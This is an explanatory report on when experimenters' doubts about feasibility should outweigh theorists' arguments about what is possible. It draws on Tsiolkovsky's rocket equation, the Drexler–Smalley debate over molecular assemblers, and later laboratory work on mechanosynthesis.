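# When experimenters' doubts about feasibility should outweigh theorists' arguments about what is possible

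## What does each side claim when theorists and experimenters disagree?

Theorists and experimenters often disagree about whether a new technology is feasible. A theorist argues from accepted physics or mathematics that a certain machine could exist. An experimenter who works with the relevant materials every day replies that the machine will not work, that nobody can build it by the proposed route, or that it will take far longer than the theorist supposes. Such disputes have run for decades over fusion power and over molecular assemblers, proposed machines that would build products by guiding reactive molecules into place. The engineer Eric Drexler defended the idea of assemblers, while the chemist Richard Smalley thought they were impossible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, has similarly divided theorists from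 machine-learning researchers. There is also a dispute over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how long it would last.

Most people with a stake in such a dispute can check neither the calculation nor the experiment, but still have to decide whom to believe. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy was in that position around 2015, when it looked into atomically precise manufacturing, roughly the kind of production that assemblers would make possible. Its staff interviewed five people who knew the subject rather than trying to settle the technical arguments themselves, and reported separately on whether the technology was possible in principle, how anyone might develop it, and when. The interviewees agreed more on the first question than on the other two. They generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle. On the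 route, three of them favoured building up from self-assembling biological molecules such as DNA, while another preferred microscopes that move atoms one at a time. On timing, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a fellow advocate, thought a decade might be enough given heavy investment and agreement about the route; the other three expected it to take longer. Anyone who asked the five only whether the technology was "feasible" would have got something close to a yes and missed most of this disagreement.

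In this report, a capability argument is reasoning from accepted physical or mathematical principles to the conclusion that people could build or do something. A feasibility doubt is a judgement that they cannot, or that they cannot do so by the claimed route or date, or at the claimed cost. An experimenter, or bench scientist, is someone who does hands-on work on the steps in dispute. Eminence in a related field does not count, so a person who tests rocket engines is an outsider on how the human body copes with weightlessness.

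### Four levels of claim

"It can be done" may mean any of four things:

1. Known laws allow it.
2. Someone has demonstrated a key step.
3. A full route exists from present tools to the finished thing.
4. Someone will finish it by a given date and at a given cost.

A design may obey every law of physics and still depend on a part that nobody knows how to make. A laboratory may then make that part once and be no nearer to making a billion of them or connecting them. Even people who have working devices get dates wrong. *Limits to computation* (2014), a review in the journal Nature, reports that the chip industry's consensus forecasts once predicted 10 gigahertz for a generation of processors that ran at 3 to 4, and that a 2004 roadmap for quantum computing expected machines with 50 quantum bits by 2012. The review attributes this optimism partly to forecasters who assumed technical solutions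 long before anyone had developed them.

Doubts also need to be sorted by level. A proof that something breaks a law of physics rules it out at all four levels, but few feasibility doubts are of that kind. In "Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems", a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones grants that Drexler's proposals do not obviously violate physical law and that his book *Nanosystems* contains no obvious error that would quickly invalidate it. Jones still sees serious practical difficulties, and he told Open Philanthropy that he doubted anyone could get from soft, biological machinery to the hard, dry kind that Drexler has in mind. That is a level-three doubt, and it could be entirely sound even if Drexler is entirely right at level one.

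The level of a disagreement affects which side has to argue its case. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, holds that scientists should check a design for specific errors and, if they find none, should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. That is reasonable at level one, where a critic's sense that the machine looks absurd counts for little if the calculation uses accepted physics correctly. It is less reasonable at level three. A chemist who asks how anyone would make the first tool has found no error in the calculation, but has raised a difficulty that the calculation doesn't address. The theorist then has to answer it.

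### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called the most careful kind of capability argument "exploratory engineering", which means working out from known science what future machines could do before anyone can build them. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010), ordinary design leads to a product, while exploratory design leads only to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce.

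Nobody can test such a design and learn from how it breaks, so designers allow for mistakes with wide safety margins. Phoenix quotes the rules that Drexler set himself in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, which were to reject any device that would need materials stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models, and to aim only at "lower bounds" on performance, meaning a level that the real thing should at least reach. If a calculation shows that a strut will bear ten times its load, the strut will hold even if the calculation is wrong by a factor of five. A commercial engineer would call this waste, since a competitor would sell a lighter strut. The exploratory engineer has no competitors and can accept a clumsy design, as long as the conclusion holds despite any errors.

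A second protection is that one design represents many possible designs. Critics object that some part of any early design will inevitably prove unworkable. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a study of machines that copy themselves, answers that a technical problem usually has several solutions, so the failure of one part need not make the whole design fail. This is often true, but "usually" generalises from technologies that people already know well. An experimenter who has tried the alternatives may be the best judge of whether it holds for a new technology. Margins have a similar limit. They cover errors in the quantities the designer thought to calculate, but a physical effect the designer left out can exceed any margin.

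The method also doesn't supply a route, because its practitioners pick designs they can analyse, which may not be designs anyone can make. Drexler acknowledges this in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). Soft nanotechnology, in which molecules assemble themselves in solution, is relatively simple to fabricate but hard to design. Nobody can yet fabricate hard nanotechnology, which uses stiff parts and gears, although it is simple to design. The designs for which the method gives the firmest answer at level one can therefore be the furthest from what present tools can make.

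In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physical law permits very powerful nanotechnology and calls *Nanosystems* impressive, but he objects that this doesn't show when the technology will arrive. He observes that Drexler's basic conclusions are equally consistent with technology growing at its current rate for another few centuries and with growth slowing tenfold and continuing for millennia. One should not, he writes, "confuse a clear vision with a short distance." Hanson's own guess of one to three centuries rests on a rough impression of progress to date and deserves little weight, but his objection does not depend on it.

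The two sides also differ over what counts as evidence. In *Small, but Determined*, the historian Cyrus Mody (2004) observes that most scientists confine themselves to the materials and instruments they have now, while Drexler reasons about what people could do with tools that today's tools might one day make. Drexler treats the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins, as proof that people can program molecular machines to build complex molecules. Critics who reject the comparison between cells and engineered machinery don't accept this proof, because they think the ribosome shows only what cells can do.

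### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

The model case for exploratory engineering, and Drexler's favourite, is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who never experimented with rockets. In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), he asked how fast a rocket could go if it carried its own fuel and expelled the burnt gases behind it.

His derivation needs only the conservation of momentum. Let R be the mass of the rocket without fuel, F the mass of fuel at the start, and u the speed at which the gases leave the rocket. When the rocket expels a little gas backwards, it gains as much forward momentum as the gas carries away. As the fuel burns, the rocket grows lighter, so each further kilogram of gas adds more speed than the last. Adding up all these small gains, in empty space and without gravity, gives the final speed v:

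v = u × ln(1 + F/R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. Doubling the exhaust speed doubles the final speed, while doubling the fuel adds much less. Reaching a high speed therefore depends almost entirely on finding a fuel with a fast exhaust.

Tsiolkovsky chose hydrogen and oxygen, which released more heat per kilogram of product than any other pair he knew of. If all that heat, about 16 million joules per kilogram, became motion, the water vapour would leave at about 5,700 metres per second. The table compares this with an exhaust speed of 2,000 metres per second, a generous estimate for gunpowder.

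| Fuel per kilogram of everything else | Final speed with hydrogen and oxygen | Final speed with a 2,000 m/s exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 7,900 m/s | 2,800 m/s |
| 6 kg | 11,100 m/s | 3,900 m/s |
| 193 kg | 30,000 m/s | 10,500 m/s |

Reaching a low orbit around the Earth takes a speed of about 7,900 metres per second, and leaving the Earth for good takes about 11,200. A rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen needs slightly more than three times its own mass in fuel to reach orbit and slightly more than six times to leave for good. With powder, whose exhaust is slower, reaching orbit would take some 51 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram of everything else, including the casing that holds the powder. In his own comparison in 1909, the American physicist Robert Goddard found that 45 kilograms of hydrogen and oxygen could send one kilogram away from the Earth for ever, and that it would take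 nearly fifty times as much gunpowder. By then he had already set solid fuels aside as impractical given the state of technology, according to *The origins of liquid fueled rockets* (Launius and Coopersmith, 2025).

That last qualification mattered because chemists later made much better solid fuels, and in 1961 NASA's Scout rocket, which burned nothing else, put a satellite into orbit. The early calculations of what rockets could do have held up better than those of what they could not do. One workable design is enough to show that something is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design, including those that use materials nobody has invented yet.

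The positive half was less exact than its reputation suggests. Tsiolkovsky assumed the best case for exhaust speed, in which all the heat becomes motion, but real hydrogen engines manage only about 4,400 metres per second. Gravity and air resistance also raise the total speed a rocket must generate to reach orbit to about 9,400 metres per second. Tsiolkovsky knew about gravity's effect, and noted that a rocket whose thrust only matches its weight hangs in the air until its fuel runs out. With those figures a single rocket needs about seven and a half times its own mass in fuel, where he had calculated three. His conclusion survived because a rocket can be built in stages. Hermann Oberth, another theorist, showed in the 1920s what a rocket gains by carrying a second rocket on top and dropping the empty first one. If two such stages each supply half the speed, each has to burn only about twice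 the mass that remains when it has finished.

Tsiolkovsky had thus established level one, that chemical fuels hold enough energy for their weight to take a vehicle into space. He wrote that the full solution would take "a thousand times more work" than he had done. Drexler, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), said the missing pieces were chiefly the engineering expertise and metalworking needed for large aerospace vehicles. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which calls for exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, says the first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. Epoch AI presents Tsiolkovsky as a success for the method but concedes that it selected its examples to make the point. Without a count of the failures, the rocket shows that the method can work, but not how often.

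Tsiolkovsky was sometimes plainly wrong about practical details. He wrote in 1903 that liquefying hydrogen involved no special difficulty, though the chemist James Dewar had first managed it only about five years earlier. By 1911 Tsiolkovsky was calling it difficult, and near the end of his life he judged hydrogen unsuitable because it was so light and so hard to store. Goddard, who did build rockets, turned to gasoline with liquid oxygen. Some of the skill needed to use hydrogen came from thermonuclear research. *Liquid Hydrogen as a Propulsion Fuel, 1945-1959* (Sloop, 1978) devotes a chapter to the hydrogen technology that grew out of that research, including the mobile equipment of 1952 to 1954. The rocket equation was correct throughout, but a low-temperature physicist who said in 1903 that nobody could fill a rocket's tanks with liquid hydrogen, using any equipment then in sight, would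 have been right for about half a century.

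## What did Drexler and Smalley disagree about?

Eric Drexler published his first paper on building with molecules in 1981. He made the idea famous five years later with *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about assemblers that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. He starts with the physical constraints on molecular machines, such as how far heat makes a tiny arm shake and how much energy moving parts waste. He then designs bearings, gears, computers and factories, and discusses how to reach them from existing chemistry. The designs depend on mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking chosen chemical bonds by positioning the reacting molecules mechanically. Drexler calculated that, with suitable molecules, a machine could perform about a million such steps a second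 and make errors as rarely as a computer's switches do, but he had built nothing to test this.

Richard Smalley was an experimental chemist at Rice University. In 1985 he and his colleagues discovered buckminsterfullerene, a hollow cage of sixty carbon atoms, for which he shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He then worked on carbon nanotubes. He supported nanotechnology and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him on it.

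Smalley only partly counts as an experimenter on the steps in dispute. He knew firsthand how carbon atoms bond, but fullerenes and nanotubes form by themselves, and nobody places their atoms with a tool. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* goes further and likens organic chemists who judge assemblers to Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. The comparison is unfair because an assembler would have to make and break chemical bonds, which chemists do routinely, whereas an atomic bomb gets its energy from a process that ordinary explosives don't involve.

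### What chemists objected to in 1990

Chemists had raised many of the same difficulties a decade before Smalley's best-known attack. For *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990), Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists he respected. Many laughed and called the predictions impossible, while others refused to comment. Some gave reasons, including an MIT chemistry professor who objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts although they vibrate and bend. Drexler answered that every machine part vibrates and bends, and that he had calculated the effect of heat on the arms and computers he proposed.

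The objection that looked most damaging came from Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, who said that some of the structures in Drexler's mechanical computer could not exist. One of them contained a ring of four atoms resembling cyclobutadiene, a molecule so unstable that it begins to react at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler pointed out that it reacts with other copies of itself. Danheiser was right about molecules in a flask, where vast numbers are free to collide, but a part fixed inside a machine would never meet another copy in the position needed to react. Drexler telephoned Danheiser, who by Drexler's account agreed.

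Garfinkel's question about tools was a stronger objection. He noted that in living things nearly every molecular fragment needs its own specially shaped protein to move it, and he asked how one arm could handle them all. Drexler replied that the arm would use a set of specialised tools with a standard handle, and that a limited set could build a wide variety of products, as a limited set of reactions does in synthetic chemistry. Garfinkel thought this merely restated the question. He was right to press it, because nobody knew how many reactions would work with such tools.

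He also complained that if he proved one arrangement of atoms impossible, Drexler could draw another. An exploratory engineer regards that freedom as a strength, but to a critic it means that no particular failure counts against the idea. Drexler meant that each reaction would add one or several atoms to the product, but he admitted that he had "sometimes used language that may suggest literal atom-by-atom construction", and this loose wording caused trouble later.

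### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley's own objections were mild at first. In November 1997 he gave the keynote talk at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. Afterwards he told Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, that a reaction generally involves 10 or 20 atoms close to where the new bond forms. Each atom can move in three directions, so 20 atoms have 60 separate motions to control. A bare robotic finger could not control them, he said, but with a catalyst or an enzyme at the fingertip, "I think you can do it."

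Four years later Smalley no longer thought so. In the September 2001 issue of Scientific American, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". The core of his argument was two problems he called fundamental, which Finney (2001) quoted in *Re*, a post to a mailing list.

The "fat fingers" problem is a lack of space. The electrons that bind atoms together respond to every atom nearby, so a machine that inserts one atom also disturbs the bonds around it. Smalley concluded that the machine would need an extra arm to control each neighbouring atom. The whole site is about a nanometre across, roughly the width of four zinc atoms, so a dozen fingers, which are themselves made of atoms, will not fit.

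Smalley argued that a finger would often be unable to release an atom in the right spot, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem. A finger that holds an atom firmly enough to carry it has in effect bonded with it, so the atom will move to the product only if it binds more strongly there or if something supplies the energy to pull it off.

Both arguments start from sound chemistry, but the first also assumes that a separate finger must hold each atom. Drexler and seven colleagues denied this in a rebuttal later in 2001, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the same answer in more detail. Many reactions have only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip brings up the other, and each molecule's own bonds hold the rest of its atoms in place. The experimenters Ho and Lee had already joined two reactants this way with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine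 tip can move single atoms and molecules. That was a level-two result, though for one simple step.

The other counterexample was the ribosome, which joins amino acids in a specified order without gripping individual atoms. If either finger problem were fundamental, ribosomes could not work. The ribosome therefore refutes Smalley's level-one claim as he stated it, but it doesn't show that a machine could build diamond in the same way.

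Stickiness is a problem for only some reactions, so the assembler's supporters needed to find reactions in which the tool would release its atom. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on assemblers, described one in KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003). A tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond and pushes it into a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, where it attaches. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon behind. Merkle and a colleague had worked out the reaction with standard quantum-chemistry calculations, so it answered Smalley in principle, but nobody had yet carried it out.

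So Smalley had refuted a machine that Drexler had not proposed. He also imagined an assembler placing up to a billion atoms a second, a thousand times the rate in *Nanosystems*. Smalley's mistake is partly excusable because Drexler had talked of building atom by atom. But *Engines of Creation*, the book that had drawn Smalley into the field, already described an assembler holding a large molecule and bringing a small one against it.

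### Enzymes, water and dry machines

In April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter accusing him of misrepresenting Drexler's work. He wrote that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither had nor needed what he called "Smalley fingers". He also asked Smalley to support an independent review of the idea.

No reply had come by July, when Drexler (2003), in *Toward closure*, compared three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley had told a Senate committee that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take magic fingers, and in March 2003 he again described the ultimate nanotechnology as building one atom at a time. The contradiction is partly verbal, because "one atom at a time" can mean deciding where each atom ends up, as any careful synthesis does, or gripping each atom while moving it there. Both men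 had used such phrases without saying which they meant.

Smalley's answer appeared that December in Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the four letters in the exchange, beginning with Drexler's from April. Smalley welcomed their agreement that the fingers were impossible. He also agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme. But enzymes, he argued, work in water, which folds them into shape and dissolves the charged particles they need. They therefore can't build anything that water would destroy, and life has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler wanted enzyme-like precision without water, he would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

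Smalley's argument about water was much better than his argument about fingers, because he tried to make Drexler choose between two kinds of assembler. One that worked in water would be feasible but could make little beyond wood, flesh and bone, while one that worked without water would need chemistry that nobody had developed.

Drexler chose the dry option. His factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on a solvent and random motion. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site would do what a solvent or catalyst usually does. The machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. It would then hold the chosen pair in the best position while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. At a million steps a second,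 that allows up to about a million attempts at each bond. Drexler cited *Nanosystems* for the analysis and said it had withstood a decade of scrutiny.

Drexler never explained why he had mentioned enzymes in his April letter. They were a fair example of precise chemistry that doesn't require a finger for each atom, but Smalley had taken them as a description of the tool Drexler proposed. In his last letter, Smalley complained that he had led Drexler into a room to talk about real chemistry, and that Drexler had walked out and gone back to his "mechanical world".

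Smalley was wrong, or at least overstated his case, when he said that enzymes can work only in water. Drexler replied that experiments by Alexander Klibanov at MIT since 1984 had shown many enzymes working without it. His reply was published on KurzweilAI, a website run by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who sided with him. The experiments don't rule out Smalley's broader suspicion that an enzyme-like tool needs some liquid around it, and they don't show such a tool making silicon or metal. Chemists do make both by other means, and they grow nanotubes, Smalley's own speciality, from hot gas, so chemistry without water is plainly possible. But nobody had shown dry chemistry that a machine could direct, bond by bond, to build a complicated object.

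Six months later, in a letter to the same magazine titled *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but of none willing to endorse the core of the new argument, that controlled chemical synthesis needs water. Some readers had suggested that thermodynamics might forbid precise manufacturing. Drexler answered that the same reasoning would rule out crystals and living things. He invited specific criticism of the published work. The lack of a defender counts somewhat against the claim about water, although only Drexler reported it and chemists had little reason to join a bad-tempered quarrel. It hardly bears on Smalley's conclusion, which a chemist could accept for other reasons.

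### A very short list

Smalley gave one of those reasons in his final letter. When two molecules react, their atoms move together along a particular path, and Smalley argued that pushing the molecules together along a few directions would not keep them on it. He granted that a robot arm would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had already argued that if some conditions gave the wrong product, the designer should choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and products that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list".

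An arm that holds a molecule rigidly fixes six of Smalley's 60 motions, three of position and three of angle. Whether that is enough depends on how well the molecule's own bonds constrain the rest. In a small, stiff molecule, such as the one in Merkle's calculation, they may do so very well, but in others they will not. Drexler needed only a short list of reactions, as long as they could build his machines, but he had not shown that they could. Neither man could settle the matter by argument, and relevant experiments were still appearing in 2026.

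This objection belongs between levels two and three. It concerns how many of the necessary steps anyone could actually perform, even if *Nanosystems* contains no errors in physics. It is also the one point in the exchange where a chemist's experience of reactions that go wrong adds information that the calculations may leave out.

Drexler's account of how to build an assembler was even less detailed. In the December exchange he proposed using self-assembly, perhaps with the help of scanning microscopes, to build molecular machines that work in solution. Those machines would give people some control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build better machines. This was a sensible direction for research, and several laboratories were already working on its early parts, but it left out nearly everything a builder would need. Drexler didn't say what the first machine would be or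 what reactions it would perform, and he didn't explain how soft machines in water would make the first stiff parts that work without water. In 1990 he had said that chemists considered a structure of a hundred atoms large, while an assembler's arm would probably have about a million. *Nanosystems* puts the arm at four million atoms but doesn't specify where each one goes.

Smalley asked how such a machine would detect errors and replace damaged parts. Drexler answered with computers, conveyors and spare components, which would be useful in a finished factory but would not help anyone build the first one.

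Both men then drew conclusions that this gap did not support. Smalley told Drexler that by failing to provide a working strategy, he had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. That treated a gap at level three as a failure at level one. Drexler blamed the slow progress of American research on "the dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing was infeasible, as if sound physics at level one had settled the question at level three. His allies went on to level four. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* noted that 45 years had separated the first simple self-copying blocks, worked by hand, from the first automatic self-copying machine. Counting another 45 years from the 1970s, when biologists assembled living amoebas from parts of other amoebas, gave a date of 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler, but none was built in those years. The method was weak because nothing connects the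 pace of toy blocks with that of molecular machinery. Smalley had told a journalist in 2000 that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Drexler quoted the remark against him in April 2003, but its first half applies to Drexler's own side.

### Public fear and federal money

Both men had reasons to want a particular answer. Smalley was the leading scientific advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme, and feared that stories of runaway machines would turn the public against it. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published a much-discussed warning in Wired in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reports that Smalley called self-copying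 nanorobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" while speaking up for the Initiative in a government report. At the end of the December exchange, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," and described a talk he had given to about 700 school pupils near Houston. Nearly half of the 30 best essays they had written for the occasion assumed that such robots were possible, and most expressed deep worry about them.

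Drexler had his life's work and an institute to defend. He also wanted federal money, for a coordinated engineering programme, and argued that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself. He had warned about its dangers since 1986, and thought the public would react worse in the end if it were falsely assured that the technology was impossible.

Congress had passed a bill authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology only days before the letters appeared. An earlier version would have ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis reported that the final version instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, had told a reporter that the group asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the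 original study. The change suited Smalley's allies and deprived Drexler of the review he had been asking for.

These interests are a reason to be cautious about either man's unsupported opinion, but they don't show whether any of the arguments is sound. Smalley's argument about fingers failed because two molecules can react without a finger on every atom, and his interest in grants has no bearing on that. His doubt about the length of the list would be just as strong if it came from a chemist with no stake in the Initiative, and Drexler's enthusiasm for his own machines didn't answer it.

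## What have laboratories shown about building with single molecules since then?

The experiments of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, were closer than Smalley's to the steps in dispute. His group had spent about ten years moving single molecules across surfaces with scanning probe microscopes, such as the scanning tunnelling microscope. He did not repeat Smalley's argument about fingers, and IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes his view that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and raised flawed objections to its chemistry. Moriarty's own doubts were about what anyone could do in a laboratory, and Drexler's reply to Smalley did not answer them.

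### Doubts specific enough to test

By late 2004 Moriarty had a specific proposal to examine from Robert Freitas, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* with Merkle, for the first steps of mechanosynthesis with diamond. A diamond crystal would grow on a small tool molecule, take the shape of an upside-down pyramid, and serve as the molecule's handle. In an eight-page letter, which Jones introduced in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Moriarty doubted that the crystal would take that shape. Chris Phoenix had said that experiments already supported the idea, but in the work he cited, diamond had grown from seed molecules without forming pyramids. Freitas's alternative was to lower a broken microscope tip onto the tool molecule and let the two bond at random. He admitted that this gave poor control over the tool's position and angle. Moriarty took this to mean errors of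 at least an atom's width, though the purpose of the method was atomic precision.

Moriarty also complained that *Nanosystems* draws arms and gears in detail but glosses over the reactions that would make them. He said that when he questioned one reaction, Drexler replied that another could take its place. Jones thought this habit was a problem, because every system that people try and discard leaves them further from a machine that can make almost anything chemistry permits. The reaction Moriarty had questioned needs two tools at almost the same spot, and he argued that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would get in each other's way. A reader of the blog answered that the drawing showed a mature technology, so the shape of present-day tips didn't matter. That reply is fair at level one but doesn't help at level three.

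He made his bluntest objection in early 2005, in the comments on a second post called *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* The most basic tool in *Nanosystems* is an ethynyl radical, a pair of carbon atoms with an unused bond at its end, which would pull a hydrogen atom off a surface. Nobody had made it work. Laboratories had removed hydrogen with electric fields, but he did not count that as mechanosynthesis and was frustrated when advocates cited such results as support. He had sketched a seven-step building cycle and thought it far beyond what laboratories could then do. He wrote that a 20% success rate in a simulation "does not bode well for an experiment". He asked how anyone would recharge a used tool and keep errors rare, and he warned that completing one cycle would not "open the flood gates" to molecular manufacturing.

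Jones's criticism was more about the finished machines. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, posted on Soft Machines around the end of 2005, he pointed out that atoms at a clean surface usually rearrange themselves, and that experimenters had found a graphite-like coating on some small diamond clusters. A diamond gear a few nanometres wide is nearly all surface, so it might not keep its shape. Heat would make the parts and their mountings wobble. Where he could compare *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations of sliding diamond, the book's estimates of friction were much too low. Drexler had described the motor only in outline. The machinery would also need an almost perfect vacuum inside while taking in raw materials from outside, through valves that nobody had designed in detail. Jones also saw no workable path from existing tools to these machines.

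For each problem, he named the calculations or experiments that would help resolve it. In the discussion under the post, he said he would reject a $50 million programme to develop the technology but would award $2 million for preliminary studies. He also called a 15-year timetable "simply not credible". Nobody built an assembler in those 15 years, so he was right at level four.

The study of molecular self-assembly that Congress had ordered became a chapter of *A Matter of Size* (2006), by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. The council also considered molecular manufacturing. According to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, it could find no verifiable experiments to support predictions of how reliable such manufacturing would be, and it called for demonstrations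 that would supply "ground truth for abstract models". Freitas and Merkle write in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* that the council asked advocates to identify research that biochemists were not already doing, define a few basic experiments on which the long-term goals depended, and outline proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in themselves. This was sensible, because untested calculations justified some fairly cheap experiments but not yet the large engineering programme that Drexler had asked for.

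### The Nottingham project

Moriarty did some of the experiments himself. His public argument with Phoenix had led to private discussions with Freitas, and in 2008 a British research council awarded him £1.53 million for five years of work, starting that October. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*, he set out to test calculations that Freitas and Merkle had published in April. They had worked out a small set of tools that could remove hydrogen from diamond, add carbon and put hydrogen back, as well as recharge themselves and build new tools of the same kinds. Nobody had yet rigorously tested such predictions in a laboratory.

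Moriarty got most of his results on silicon because diamond proved difficult to work with. Foresight Institute's *2013 conference video* summarises a conference that January where he was asked about the diamond work. He said that diamond surfaces were very hard to make and to image, although some recent samples from Australia looked promising. On a clean silicon surface, the atoms pair up and each pair tilts like a seesaw. At about 5 kelvin, close to absolute zero, the group could bring a tip near a chosen pair and pull its lower atom up, so that the pair tilted the other way. They applied no voltage, so mechanical force alone moved the atom, though neighbouring pairs also flipped because strain in the crystal connects them.

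The tip itself was a harder problem. Its atoms kept rearranging as it worked, so the group often could not tell what was touching the surface. One solution was to attach a molecule of buckminsterfullerene, Smalley's discovery, to the end of the tip. A single surface atom with an unused bond was sharper than anything on the tip, so scanning the tip over it produced an image of the tip instead of the surface.

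The project therefore showed that mechanical force can control single atoms, but by that date it had not produced the diamond chemistry it set out to test. In *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues (2015) were still seeking money to build a small three-dimensional particle one atom at a time, which they called "an exceptionally challenging goal". A few months earlier, in an interview for Open Philanthropy's inquiry, published as GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty estimated, "speaking optimistically", that laboratories might build such particles in about 30 years, by a method that would not scale up. He expected silicon to be easier than diamond, because experimenters can prepare larger flat areas of it with few defects. Theorists had favoured diamond for its stiffness, and their calculations did not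 show how hard it was to prepare. When the blogger titotal investigated the field in 2023 for *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Moriarty again answered the questions about experiments.

### How to place two carbon atoms

The main theorists' papers on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped in 2011 and "lots of patent applications" took their place, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a post by one of the researchers involved. In August 2025 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, began to publish experiments. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company have funded the work, and Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers. In December 2025 the company reported that it had mechanically removed single hydrogen atoms from silicon in 27 of 28 attempts, using a tool that ended in an ethynyl radical, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*,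 a commentary in a cryonics newsletter that sympathises with Drexler. This was the demonstration that Moriarty had said was missing twenty years earlier, although it was done on silicon rather than diamond.

Adding atoms came next. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny current between them that changes steeply with distance. The Nottingham group had struggled with the unknown atoms at the end of that tip. CBN reversed the arrangement. The moving part is a silicon chip with a broad, flat face, and the sharp points are tall molecules standing on a second piece of silicon underneath. When the chip moves over one of these molecules, the current gives a picture of the chip's face, and the same molecule then serves as the tool.

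Each tool molecule has a rigid cage of atoms and three legs that fix it to the silicon. A germanium atom at the top of the cage holds two carbon atoms in a line, and an iodine atom caps them so that they do not react too early. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they transferred the two carbon atoms to the chip, at 4 kelvin and in ultra-high vacuum:

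1. Hydrogen covers the face of the chip and keeps it from reacting. The experimenters use voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogen atoms on either side of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two silicon atoms that can each form a new bond.
2. They move the chip so that the tool is well away from this site, and raise the voltage to knock off the iodine cap.
3. They bring the prepared site directly over the tool and set the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction.
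4. They push the chip towards the tool and pull it back, going 50 picometres deeper each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each increase in depth they take a picture to see whether the tool has changed.
5. At some depth the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the chip withdraws, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair stays on the chip, tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
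6. They move the chip over an unused tool and take a fresh picture of the result.

The fifth step, in which bonds form and break, comes from a simulation, and nobody observed it directly. But there is good evidence that the carbon arrived. The pictures match the simulation's predictions for a carbon pair lying across the trough and do not match the surface's known defects. The tool also produces a recognisably different picture once it has lost its carbon.

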